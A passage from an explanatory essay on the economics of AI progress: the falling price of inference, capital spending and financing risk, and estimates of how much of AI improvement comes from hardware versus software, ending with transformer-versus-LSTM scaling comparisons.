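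Prices have fallen much faster in estimates that hold performance fixed. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given test score fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. But price per token is misleading if newer models use more tokens to answer the same question.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by calculating what it costs to run a whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted this formula:

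log(price of running the test) = a + b × score + c × time

The score is on a transformed scale, and c is the rate at which price changes between models with the same score. The main estimates leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a sensible buyer would ignore it.

The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems. On a test of fixing software bugs, the estimated factor was 4.7, but the estimate was based on only 13 data points and was consistent with no decline. The price fell much faster for strong models than for weak ones. On the science questions, it fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7 in the lowest.

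Gundlach and colleagues then used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to separate the causes. Many companies can host the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. If so, technical progress explains the falling price of open models, and shrinking profit margins explain any additional fall in the market as a whole. They took the contribution of chips from an earlier estimate of hardware prices and attributed the rest of the technical progress to software.

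| Yearly factor by which the price fell | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Smaller or better models and other software | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition (remainder) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All together (the three multiplied) | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The software factor includes better training data and distillation, among other things. It barely changes with the choice of hardware estimate. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% a year for chips, it is about 3.1 on both tests.

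The factor for competition is much less certain. On science questions it could easily be noise, since the estimate for open models ranges from 2.2 to 9.6. On mathematics, the makers of closed models may have found better methods that open developers hadn't yet copied, and the calculation would count the gains from those methods as competition.

Still, software seems to have lowered the price of a given capability much more than chips did in these years. Hardware can sometimes do more, as with the TPU, which brought a gain of over tenfold in one step. But that gain came from replacing general-purpose chips with specialised ones, which a company can do only once.

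### Why a finished task can cost more

The cost of a task is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and agents may work through hundreds of steps. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much inference, so it costs ten times as much as the old one.

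The cost of running the model that held the record on a given test rose by between 3 and 18 times a year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

A buyer with a fixed budget therefore sees slower progress than the headlines suggest, at least on some tests. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the science test constant, scores improved about half as fast. In mathematics, by contrast, a model that cost $0.10 to run could match what a $1.00 model had achieved three months earlier.

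Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that high inference costs will persist. Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for successful answers. Ord thinks this works largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which users have to pay for every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that the burden on any particular task is temporary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million, and the total cost had fallen to about a third. Each token must therefore have become nearly three times as expensive, so the price per token can also mislead by rising while the cost of a task falls.

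The essay estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a complex software task that an AI could first do for $50,000 would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. The decline may not last, because very small models might never be able to do some tasks, and distilled models tend to be brittle in ways that tests miss.

Ord and Epoch AI seem to be describing different customers. A firm with a fixed job, such as sorting invoices, can wait until the running cost drops below its break-even point, while a firm that always needs the strongest model will keep paying frontier prices, for a different model each year.

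### Wider access and a higher frontier

Cheaper compute helps both small and large developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The *access effect* lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people and companies can reach it. The *performance effect* raises the performance that a given budget buys, so the largest spenders can reach new capabilities.

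Falling costs can greatly widen access to AI. In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a network to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy. In 2021, it cost $5.

An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose that training a model with some new ability costs $1 billion at first and that this cost falls tenfold each year. A company that spends $100 million per model gets the ability after one year, a company that spends $1 million gets it after three, and a hobbyist who spends $10,000 gets it after five. By then the first company can train a model that would have cost $10 trillion at the start, so the hobbyist has matched the company's model from four years earlier but is as far behind its new one as before.

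The leading developers have also raised their budgets, which widens their lead further. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Large companies can also keep their best algorithms secret or design their own chips, so improvements in algorithms and chips don't reach everyone equally.

The leaders' advantage shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. A program that recognises only a fixed set of spoken commands gains little from a better speech model, so smaller developers can catch up. A small lead stays valuable where customers compete with one another. A trading firm, for example, may earn a lot from a model only slightly better than its rivals'.

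Most users never train a model, so wider access also depends on which models developers make available. Users can pay for a company's model by the token or download one whose weights the developer has released. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a single consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less. Someone who already owns such a GPU can therefore match last year's best test scores for little more than the cost of electricity.

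### Who has paid for the hardware

Neural networks first benefited from chips that other people had paid for. As an undergraduate in 1990, Dean was convinced that training a network on 64 processors instead of one would let it tackle much more interesting problems. But networks needed about a million times more computing power than the machines of 1990 had, and that much power wasn't available until around 2008.

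Video games supplied much of the demand for the chips that made this power affordable. Drawing a game's graphics and running a neural network both take many simple calculations at once. In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung made a neural network run nearly 20 times faster on a graphics chip (GPU). Four years later Rajat Raina and colleagues reported speedups of up to 72.6 times for some learning algorithms. Sales to gamers had already covered the cost of developing these chips, and researchers could buy them in a shop.

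Voice search was different because it was an AI application that justified its own chip. After the TPU, Nvidia and other GPU makers also began to design for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, and investors funded many start-ups making AI chips. AI use now paid for hardware better suited to AI, which made further uses affordable.

Today much of the demand comes from language models. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later. It lists demand for Anthropic's models and for open ones among the causes of a rush for GPUs, along with money that AI companies had raised from investors. Sold-out data centres therefore show that someone is paying for the chips, but they are weaker evidence that customers are paying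 enough for the results.

### The memory shortage

Heavy use can pay for better chips in the long run but make chips more expensive for a few years, because new factories take time to build. This happened with memory in 2026. According to the market research firm IDC, supply agreements and committed AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for making memory chips. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) gives IDC's forecast that the average smartphone would cost about 29% more in 2026 and that phone and computer shipments would each fall by about 14%.

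AI companies are paying more as well. According to Narahari (2026), in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*, Nvidia told large customers in August to expect price rises of more than 15% on AI servers shipping in early 2027, and press reports attributed the rises to memory costs.

AI servers can't easily use less memory, because a fast processor is wasted if it has to wait for data. Jouppi and colleagues had already found this in simulations of the TPU, where quadrupling memory speed tripled average performance but quadrupling the processor's clock speed made little difference.

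### Where spending runs ahead of revenue

Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These plans total up to $740 billion. The same companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

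Revenue from AI is growing quickly but is much smaller than the spending on it. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months, though the company described itself as "rapidly growing" (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*). In the third quarter it reportedly took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), which implies adjusted spending of about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue.

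Subtracting one set of figures from the other would be wrong, because data centres last for years and the four large companies also use them for search, advertising and ordinary cloud customers. But to recover the whole $740 billion over five years, the companies would need about $148 billion a year, plus enough to cover electricity, staff and interest. Each further year of building would add to that amount. OpenAI's revenue and Anthropic's figure from the spring come to about $75 billion a year, and much of that already goes to the companies that own the data centres.

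Borrowing fills part of the gap. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the large cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The cloud companies owe more than $4 trillion, including off-balance-sheet commitments such as guarantees for separate companies that own the data centres.

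In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a customer that uses the money to buy its chips. The chip maker's revenue then depends partly on its own money, though it looks like independent demand. The Bank worries that trouble in one place would now spread more easily. If investors expected less revenue from AI, the companies might struggle to meet their commitments, and funds that lost money on AI shares might have to sell other assets, including government bonds.

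The Bank also noted that AI investment had supported global growth, and it did not predict a crash. Google also built its TPU for expected future use, but the chip took only 15 months to build and Google already had a profitable business to pay for it. Today's data centres depend more on borrowed money and on revenue that may be years away. If that revenue falls short, the owners of the chips will probably rent them out for less. Small developers and users would benefit for a while, but there would be less money for the next generation of chips.

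## How much of AI progress comes from hardware and how much from software

Better software did more than better chips to lower the price of running AI in 2024 and 2025. Their contributions to what AI can do are harder to separate, because each year's leading systems combine new methods with more compute. Researchers have tried to separate them by training old and new networks to the same standard, fitting a formula to data from hundreds of systems, and running old software on new machines or new software on old ones.

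The answer also depends on whether "hardware" means better chips or all the growth in compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and that spending on AI hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Together these account for the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. A software gain can therefore be larger than the improvement in chips but still small compared with the growth in compute.

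### Training networks to a fixed standard

AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, included the right answer in its top five guesses for 79.1% of the photographs in a standard test. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much compute it took to train later networks to the same accuracy. They trained about a dozen designs, mostly with public code. For each one, they multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images the network processed before it matched AlexNet's accuracy.

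By 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. The most efficient network needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as much compute per pass. All the networks were trained on the same images, so the gain came from better algorithms, not better data.

Over the same seven years, Moore's law (the historical doubling of chip performance about every two years) would have made a given calculation 11 times cheaper. Multiplied together, the hardware and software gains made it nearly 500 times cheaper to reach AlexNet's standard. But the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, far more than cheaper chips could explain, while software improved only 25-fold.

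The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. A small change to the training schedule often made newer networks look two to four times more efficient. The method also measures only efficiency gains on tasks AI could already do. Hernandez and Brown thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress.

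### Fitting a formula to many systems

Few researchers can afford to retrain large language models, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked mostly from published results. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which software improves steadily with time:

error = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, and t is the time in years. The exponents α and β set how quickly the error falls as the model and its data grow. The factors e^(at) and e^(bt) make each parameter and each word of text count for more in later years. Ho and colleagues call this gain "algorithmic progress", but the formula cannot separate better algorithms from better text, so it measures all software progress.

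For language models, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a similar analysis of a hundred image recognition models, found a halving time of nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. The transformer, a 2017 network design that most language models now use, stood out among the inventions in the language data. It improved language models as much as using about seven times more compute would have, which is equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

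If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, software improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in that time, so effective compute, the product of the two gains, grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply can be added, physical compute supplied about 58% of this growth and software 42%.

The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues warn against relying on it. They never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. The total is also very sensitive to the halving time. They used 7.8 months, the median from their ten best versions of the formula, but the 8.4 months from their preferred version would give about half the gain.

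### Swapping old and new

In 2020, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider also compared the effects of hardware and software on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. Ho and colleagues report that solvers from 2019 running on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on hardware from 2019. Two decades of better software therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

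In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for a similar experiment with chess programs, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He wanted to know how little compute a new program needs to beat an old one running on a computer of its time, and how much compute the old program needs to beat the new one running on a modern computer. The answers may differ greatly, because programmers design for the computers of their day and an old program may waste most of a fast machine's power. In Christiano's invented example, the new program needs 1% of the old hardware, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware.

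*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* found that the 2013 version of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version. A good desktop processor became about eight times faster over those years, so software progress was equivalent to five doublings of compute and hardware progress to three. The test covered only games with 30 seconds or less of playing time.

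*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that a later version of Stockfish, running on a 1997 personal computer, would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. PC programs did not actually reach that level until around 2006.

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits, and trained it on a laptop. Karpathy used a substitute for the original images, which are probably lost. Training took 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster than the three days it had taken on a workstation in 1989.

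Karpathy then kept the network about the same size and updated the methods, for example by shifting the training images slightly so that the network saw more varied examples. Errors on 2,007 test digits fell from 82 to 32, the 60% reduction that Ho and colleagues cite. Training took almost four times as long with the new methods and would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989. After this, Karpathy began to run out of easy improvements. Adding seven times as much training data cut the errors to 24, but he expected further large gains to require a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer.

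### Algorithms in other fields

The idea that hardware and software improve at similar rates comes largely from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013). Grace looked at SAT solving, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. In these areas, software gains were roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, so software supplied roughly a third to a half of the total. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 points a year on the standard rating scale for four decades, and roughly half of this gain came from faster computers.

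Grace called the report a collection of "first glances" and warned that the examples might be too favourable, because people tend to write about algorithms that are improving quickly. In SAT competitions, which set their problems in advance, performance rose by only 5 to 15% a year. Surveys with problems chosen afterwards found much faster progress. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats Grace's estimate of 50 to 100% "with low confidence" and has not updated the evidence since 2013.

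Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced this selection problem by starting from 57 computer science textbooks. They listed every problem that a textbook author thought important enough to discuss and traced the known algorithms for each, which gave them 113 families of algorithms, such as the methods for sorting a list. About half the families improved little or not at all. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, because researchers found ways to avoid exponential growth in the number of steps.

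The speedup from a better algorithm often depends on the size of the problem. If one method takes n² steps to process n items and another takes n × log₂(n), the second is about 100 times faster for 1,000 items and about 50,000 times faster for a million. Sherry and Thompson found that 18% of algorithm families had improved faster than hardware for problems of size 1,000, 30% for problems of size one million, and 43% for problems of size one billion.

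Sherry and Thompson studied only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which neural networks do not, so these percentages don't apply to AI. But the percentages show that Grace's six areas were not typical of algorithms in general.

### Estimates of software progress in 2026

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study of language models, updated the estimate in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess is that software progress is about 10-fold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

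The range is wide partly because direct comparisons are noisy. A researcher can measure how the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time, but usually only a few models fit the comparison. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that fivefold gain in a month would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

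*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used comparisons of this kind to check its statistical estimate, and describes them as quite unreliable. Aaron Scher relied on them in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly developers can reach a capability that someone else has already achieved. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined four estimates and gave priority to one based on the falling price of running open models.

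| Estimate | What it mainly covers | Software gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with updated data | First stage of training | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical fit | First stage of training | 6 | 2–50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | First stage of training | 10 | 2–400 |
| MIRI, forecast for the next year | Catching up with earlier models | 20 | 2–200 |
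| Tadepalli | Running and training models | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |
| Anson Ho's best guess | All stages of training | 10 | 2–50 |

Even the statistical estimates may be badly biased. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the 2024 formula treats all developers' software as equally good in a given year. Some developers have better methods than others, and they probably know this when they decide how much data and compute to use.

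If the developers with the best methods use less data because they can beat their rivals without it, their models do well with little data, and data looks less valuable than it is. The formula then attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time, which makes software progress look too fast. If the developers with the best methods also have the most data, data looks more valuable than it is and software progress looks too slow.

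Whitfill roughly estimated the size of the bias using the exponent β, which measures the effect of more data. The formula divides the effect of time by β to get the rate of software progress. Ho and colleagues' fit put β at about 0.04, but experiments that kept the method fixed found about 0.37. If the experiments are right, the estimated rate is around nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first pass because the two figures could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data.

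A ninefold correction would mean that the compute needed for a given result halves only about every six years, which seems too slow. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute, and Anson Ho estimates from such comparisons that software improved 2- to 5-fold a year. Ho still calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

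Whitfill's premise is clearly right. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models and found that some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. Efficiency also varied greatly among models from the same developer. After allowing for differences between developers, they found that progress shared by the whole field between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or three- to fourfold a year.

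Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The best model at the end of their data used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start, but this exaggerates how fast the frontier moved, because they start from Meta's Llama 2 when OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. Growth of 5,000-fold would normally take about six years. Software mattered much more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold after January 2023.

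The largest gap in these estimates is post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Developers now rely on it heavily but publish little about how much compute it uses, so nobody can measure the trend reliably. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year without explaining it. The first reasoning models, which developers trained to work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly 10-fold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this as big an improvement as the transformer was, at least on some tests.

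Gains in mathematics may not be typical. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of models to estimate the highest scores that developers can reach with a given amount of compute in the first stage of training. On four of six tests, the limit estimated from earlier models also fit later ones well, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. If software were improving 10-fold a year for every kind of task, the limit should have risen on most of the tests. "Several-fold a year" is probably the most precise estimate the evidence allows, and it may not hold for every kind of task.

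### Why the shares cannot simply be added

If hardware and software gains multiply, we can use logarithms to convert each yearly growth rate into a share of the growth in effective compute. The table below shows these shares, using growth of 1.5-fold a year from better chips and 2.5-fold a year from higher spending.

| Software gain per year | Better chips | More spending | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
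| 2-fold | 20% | 45% | 34% |
| 3-fold | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| 10-fold | 11% | 25% | 64% |
| 50-fold | 8% | 18% | 75% |

Better chips account for the smallest share of AI progress throughout Anson Ho's range of estimates. Software contributes more than compute as a whole in some parts of that range but not in others.

These shares would be misleading if the value of better software depends on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found exactly this for the most important changes in language models, and at small scales software had improved less than hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them:

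capability = compute × (algorithm quality or compute, whichever is smaller)

Suppose compute and algorithm quality both start at 10, so capability is 100. Raising only algorithm quality to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because compute is still 10. Raising only compute to 1,000 increases capability 100-fold. Raising both to 1,000 increases it 10,000-fold.

The credit now depends on which comes first. If compute grows first, it brings a 100-fold gain and better algorithms then bring another, so each gets half the credit on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve first, they appear to achieve nothing and compute gets all the credit. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over the possible orders, which here gives compute 75% and algorithms 25%. This divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't predict what would happen if compute stopped growing. In this example, better algorithms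 would then achieve nothing.

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit for actual improvements in language models. Software's share ranged from about 5 to 40%, depending on which models they compared. Software accounted for 41% of the improvement between typical designs from 2012 and 2016, but only 7% between an early transformer and GPT-3. According to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Anson Ho puts little weight on this apparent decline and informally estimates software's share at about 50%, partly because the study left out post-training.

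### Why hardware and software often improve at similar rates

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson, quoting from Grace's report before its publication, asked why hardware and algorithms so often improve at similar rates. A few huge companies develop chips through closely coordinated research, while algorithms come mostly from many small groups that work on their own problems and copy one another. Yet on one production-planning problem, faster processors brought about a 1,000-fold gain over 15 years, and better algorithms brought about a 43,000-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these gains are within a factor of two of each other.

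Some of the similarity may come from the choice of examples, since Sherry and Thompson found that about half of algorithm families barely improved. The rest could be a coincidence, if researchers' independent insights happen to come at a rate similar to the progress of chips. Hanson also considered whether digital technologies improve quickly because they suit formal reasoning, but doubted this because many other digital technologies improve much more slowly.

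Alternatively, better hardware may cause better software. Researchers may already know of methods that need scale, and start using them once computers are large enough. Or they may always have plenty of good ideas, and faster computers let them run the experiments needed to test more of them. Hanson thought this last explanation roughly fitted what people said about how they design algorithms.

Karpathy's digit reader offers some evidence on each explanation. Several of the modern methods would have worked on a 1989 workstation without more scale. Researchers at the time either hadn't thought of them or couldn't run enough experiments, because a single training run took three days. Other modern methods needed scale. A tiny transformer did worse than the older type of network, and Karpathy noted that some well-known techniques only become useful in much larger networks.

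Hanson suggested testing whether hardware drives software progress by comparing algorithms that must work one step at a time with algorithms that can run in parallel. Single processors had almost stopped getting faster, while computers with many processors working in parallel were still improving. If hardware drives software, step-by-step algorithms should improve more slowly than before, and parallel algorithms should keep their pace. The rapid improvement of neural networks, which run on parallel chips, fits this prediction, but a full test would also need evidence that progress in step-by-step algorithms slowed.

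The current estimates for AI also fit the idea that hardware drives software, though only loosely. On a logarithmic scale, software progress of 10-fold a year is nearly six times as fast as the improvement in chip performance per dollar, but only 1.7 times as fast as the growth in training compute, which is within Hanson's factor of two. Both experiments and methods that need scale depend on how much compute researchers have, not just on its price. If either explains most software progress, a slowdown in compute growth would slow software too, while progress from insights that don't depend on compute could continue.

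## Methods whose advantage grows with compute

The tiny transformer that Karpathy tried on handwritten digits did worse than the older type of network, yet most large language models now use transformers. Scaling laws can describe how one method does worse than another at one amount of compute and better at a different amount.

### Why a steeper scaling law gains with scale

Part of a language model's error is unavoidable, since nobody can predict every next word of a text. The rest, called reducible error, shrinks as training compute grows. Suppose the reducible error is A × C^(−a) under an old method and B × C^(−b) under a new one, where C is training compute and the other letters are fitted constants. A and B set the height of each curve, and the exponents a and b set how steeply it falls.

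If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same error with some other amount, C′:

A × C^(−a) = B × C′^(−b)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C / C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

Only the last factor changes with compute. If a and b are equal, its exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain grows with compute. If b is smaller, the gain shrinks, and the new method eventually becomes the worse choice.

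Hans Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves for two types of network in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), commonly used for language before 2017, reads a text one word at a time and updates a running memory. A transformer directly compares the words in a passage with one another. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so each tenfold increase in compute removed about 14% of the LSTM's reducible error and 19% of the transformer's.

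With these exponents, 1 − a/b is about 0.28, and 100 times more compute multiplies the gain by about 3.6. The published fits give these approximate figures:

| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same error (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments. If the curves are extended to lower compute, they cross near 10¹³ FLOP, which an H100 can perform in about a hundredth of a second. Below that point, the LSTM would perform better. The real curves may bend before they cross, but a method that improves faster with compute can still be worse when compute is low.

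The gain also depends on whether one fixes the old method's compute or the new method's. A transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP using one-seventh of the compute, but an LSTM would need about 15 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. When the new method's compute is fixed, the gain is proportional to that compute raised to the power b/a − 1, which is about 0.39 here.

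### Eleven years of inventions, tested one at a time

Gundlach's team investigated the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one improvement at a time with its predecessor, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same error.

Most single improvements were modest. The largest, a 1.87-fold gain, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range from after each layer's main calculation to before it. A newer rule for adjusting the weights gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a better way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold. Changes to how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) falls during training made less than 5% difference.

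Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from LSTM to transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7-fold, but the team found only a 7.9-fold gain when it compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM. Similarly, four later changes to the transformer should together have given a 3.55-fold gain but gave only 1.33-fold.

They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine may run worse in an otherwise modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it, so judging the modern engine by this swap would overrate it. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Reading the gains off individual training curves instead of fitted lines gives 2.7-fold for the four changes, which is much closer to the prediction, and 5.9-fold for the full comparison with the LSTM.

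At this small scale, the total is about 76-fold, even after adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (described below). That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

The team next trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see how the gains changed with scale. Most of the inventions shifted the scaling curve without making it noticeably steeper. The scaling exponent was 0.089 for an early transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, however, grew with network size.

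A second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training text as C^0.27, where C is compute. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach's team used Chinchilla's published formula, without training new models, to calculate that this change gives a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 46-fold at 10²⁵.

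The total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute budget the team used for 2023. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, the rebalancing a factor of 3.7, and the inventions whose gains don't depend on scale a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total.

This is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000. The team suggests the gap could come from better data, better tokens, many small inventions, or an error in the exponents.

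### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest experiments used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure depends on extending the curves by a factor of roughly 100,000. Over that distance, small errors in slope lead to very large errors in the result. Holding the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way gave totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure.

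The curves fit the data closely, so settings such as the learning rate are a bigger worry than noise. These settings affect a network's results, and the best ones change with its size. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach's team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. If better settings would have helped the larger LSTMs, the experiments overstate the transformer's advantage.

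Poor settings have misled researchers before. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the standard optimizer (the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training). Developers had claimed that some of these alternatives trained models at least twice as fast. Wen and colleagues doubled AdamW's training speed by changing only the learning rate in a recipe that many of these developers had used for comparison. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

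*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a redesigned LSTM, the xLSTM, with ordinary transformers in 672 training runs, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM had a lower error for the same compute across almost five powers of ten, up to about 10²³ FLOP. Like the original LSTM, it keeps a running memory, so the compute it needs rises in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the compute for a transformer's comparisons rises with the square of the length. The saved compute can be used for a larger model. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company behind the design, and the comparison didn't include mixture-of-experts transformers.

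The 352-fold gain is therefore an advantage over the LSTMs of 2012, and it doesn't show the same advantage over every network with a running memory. I would still accept the main result without the exact multiple, because even a modest difference in slope makes much of the measured progress depend on scale.

### Gains that grow with scale, and gains that shrink

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. It can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Gundlach's team took their estimate of the gain from this design from earlier studies and treated it as twofold at every scale.

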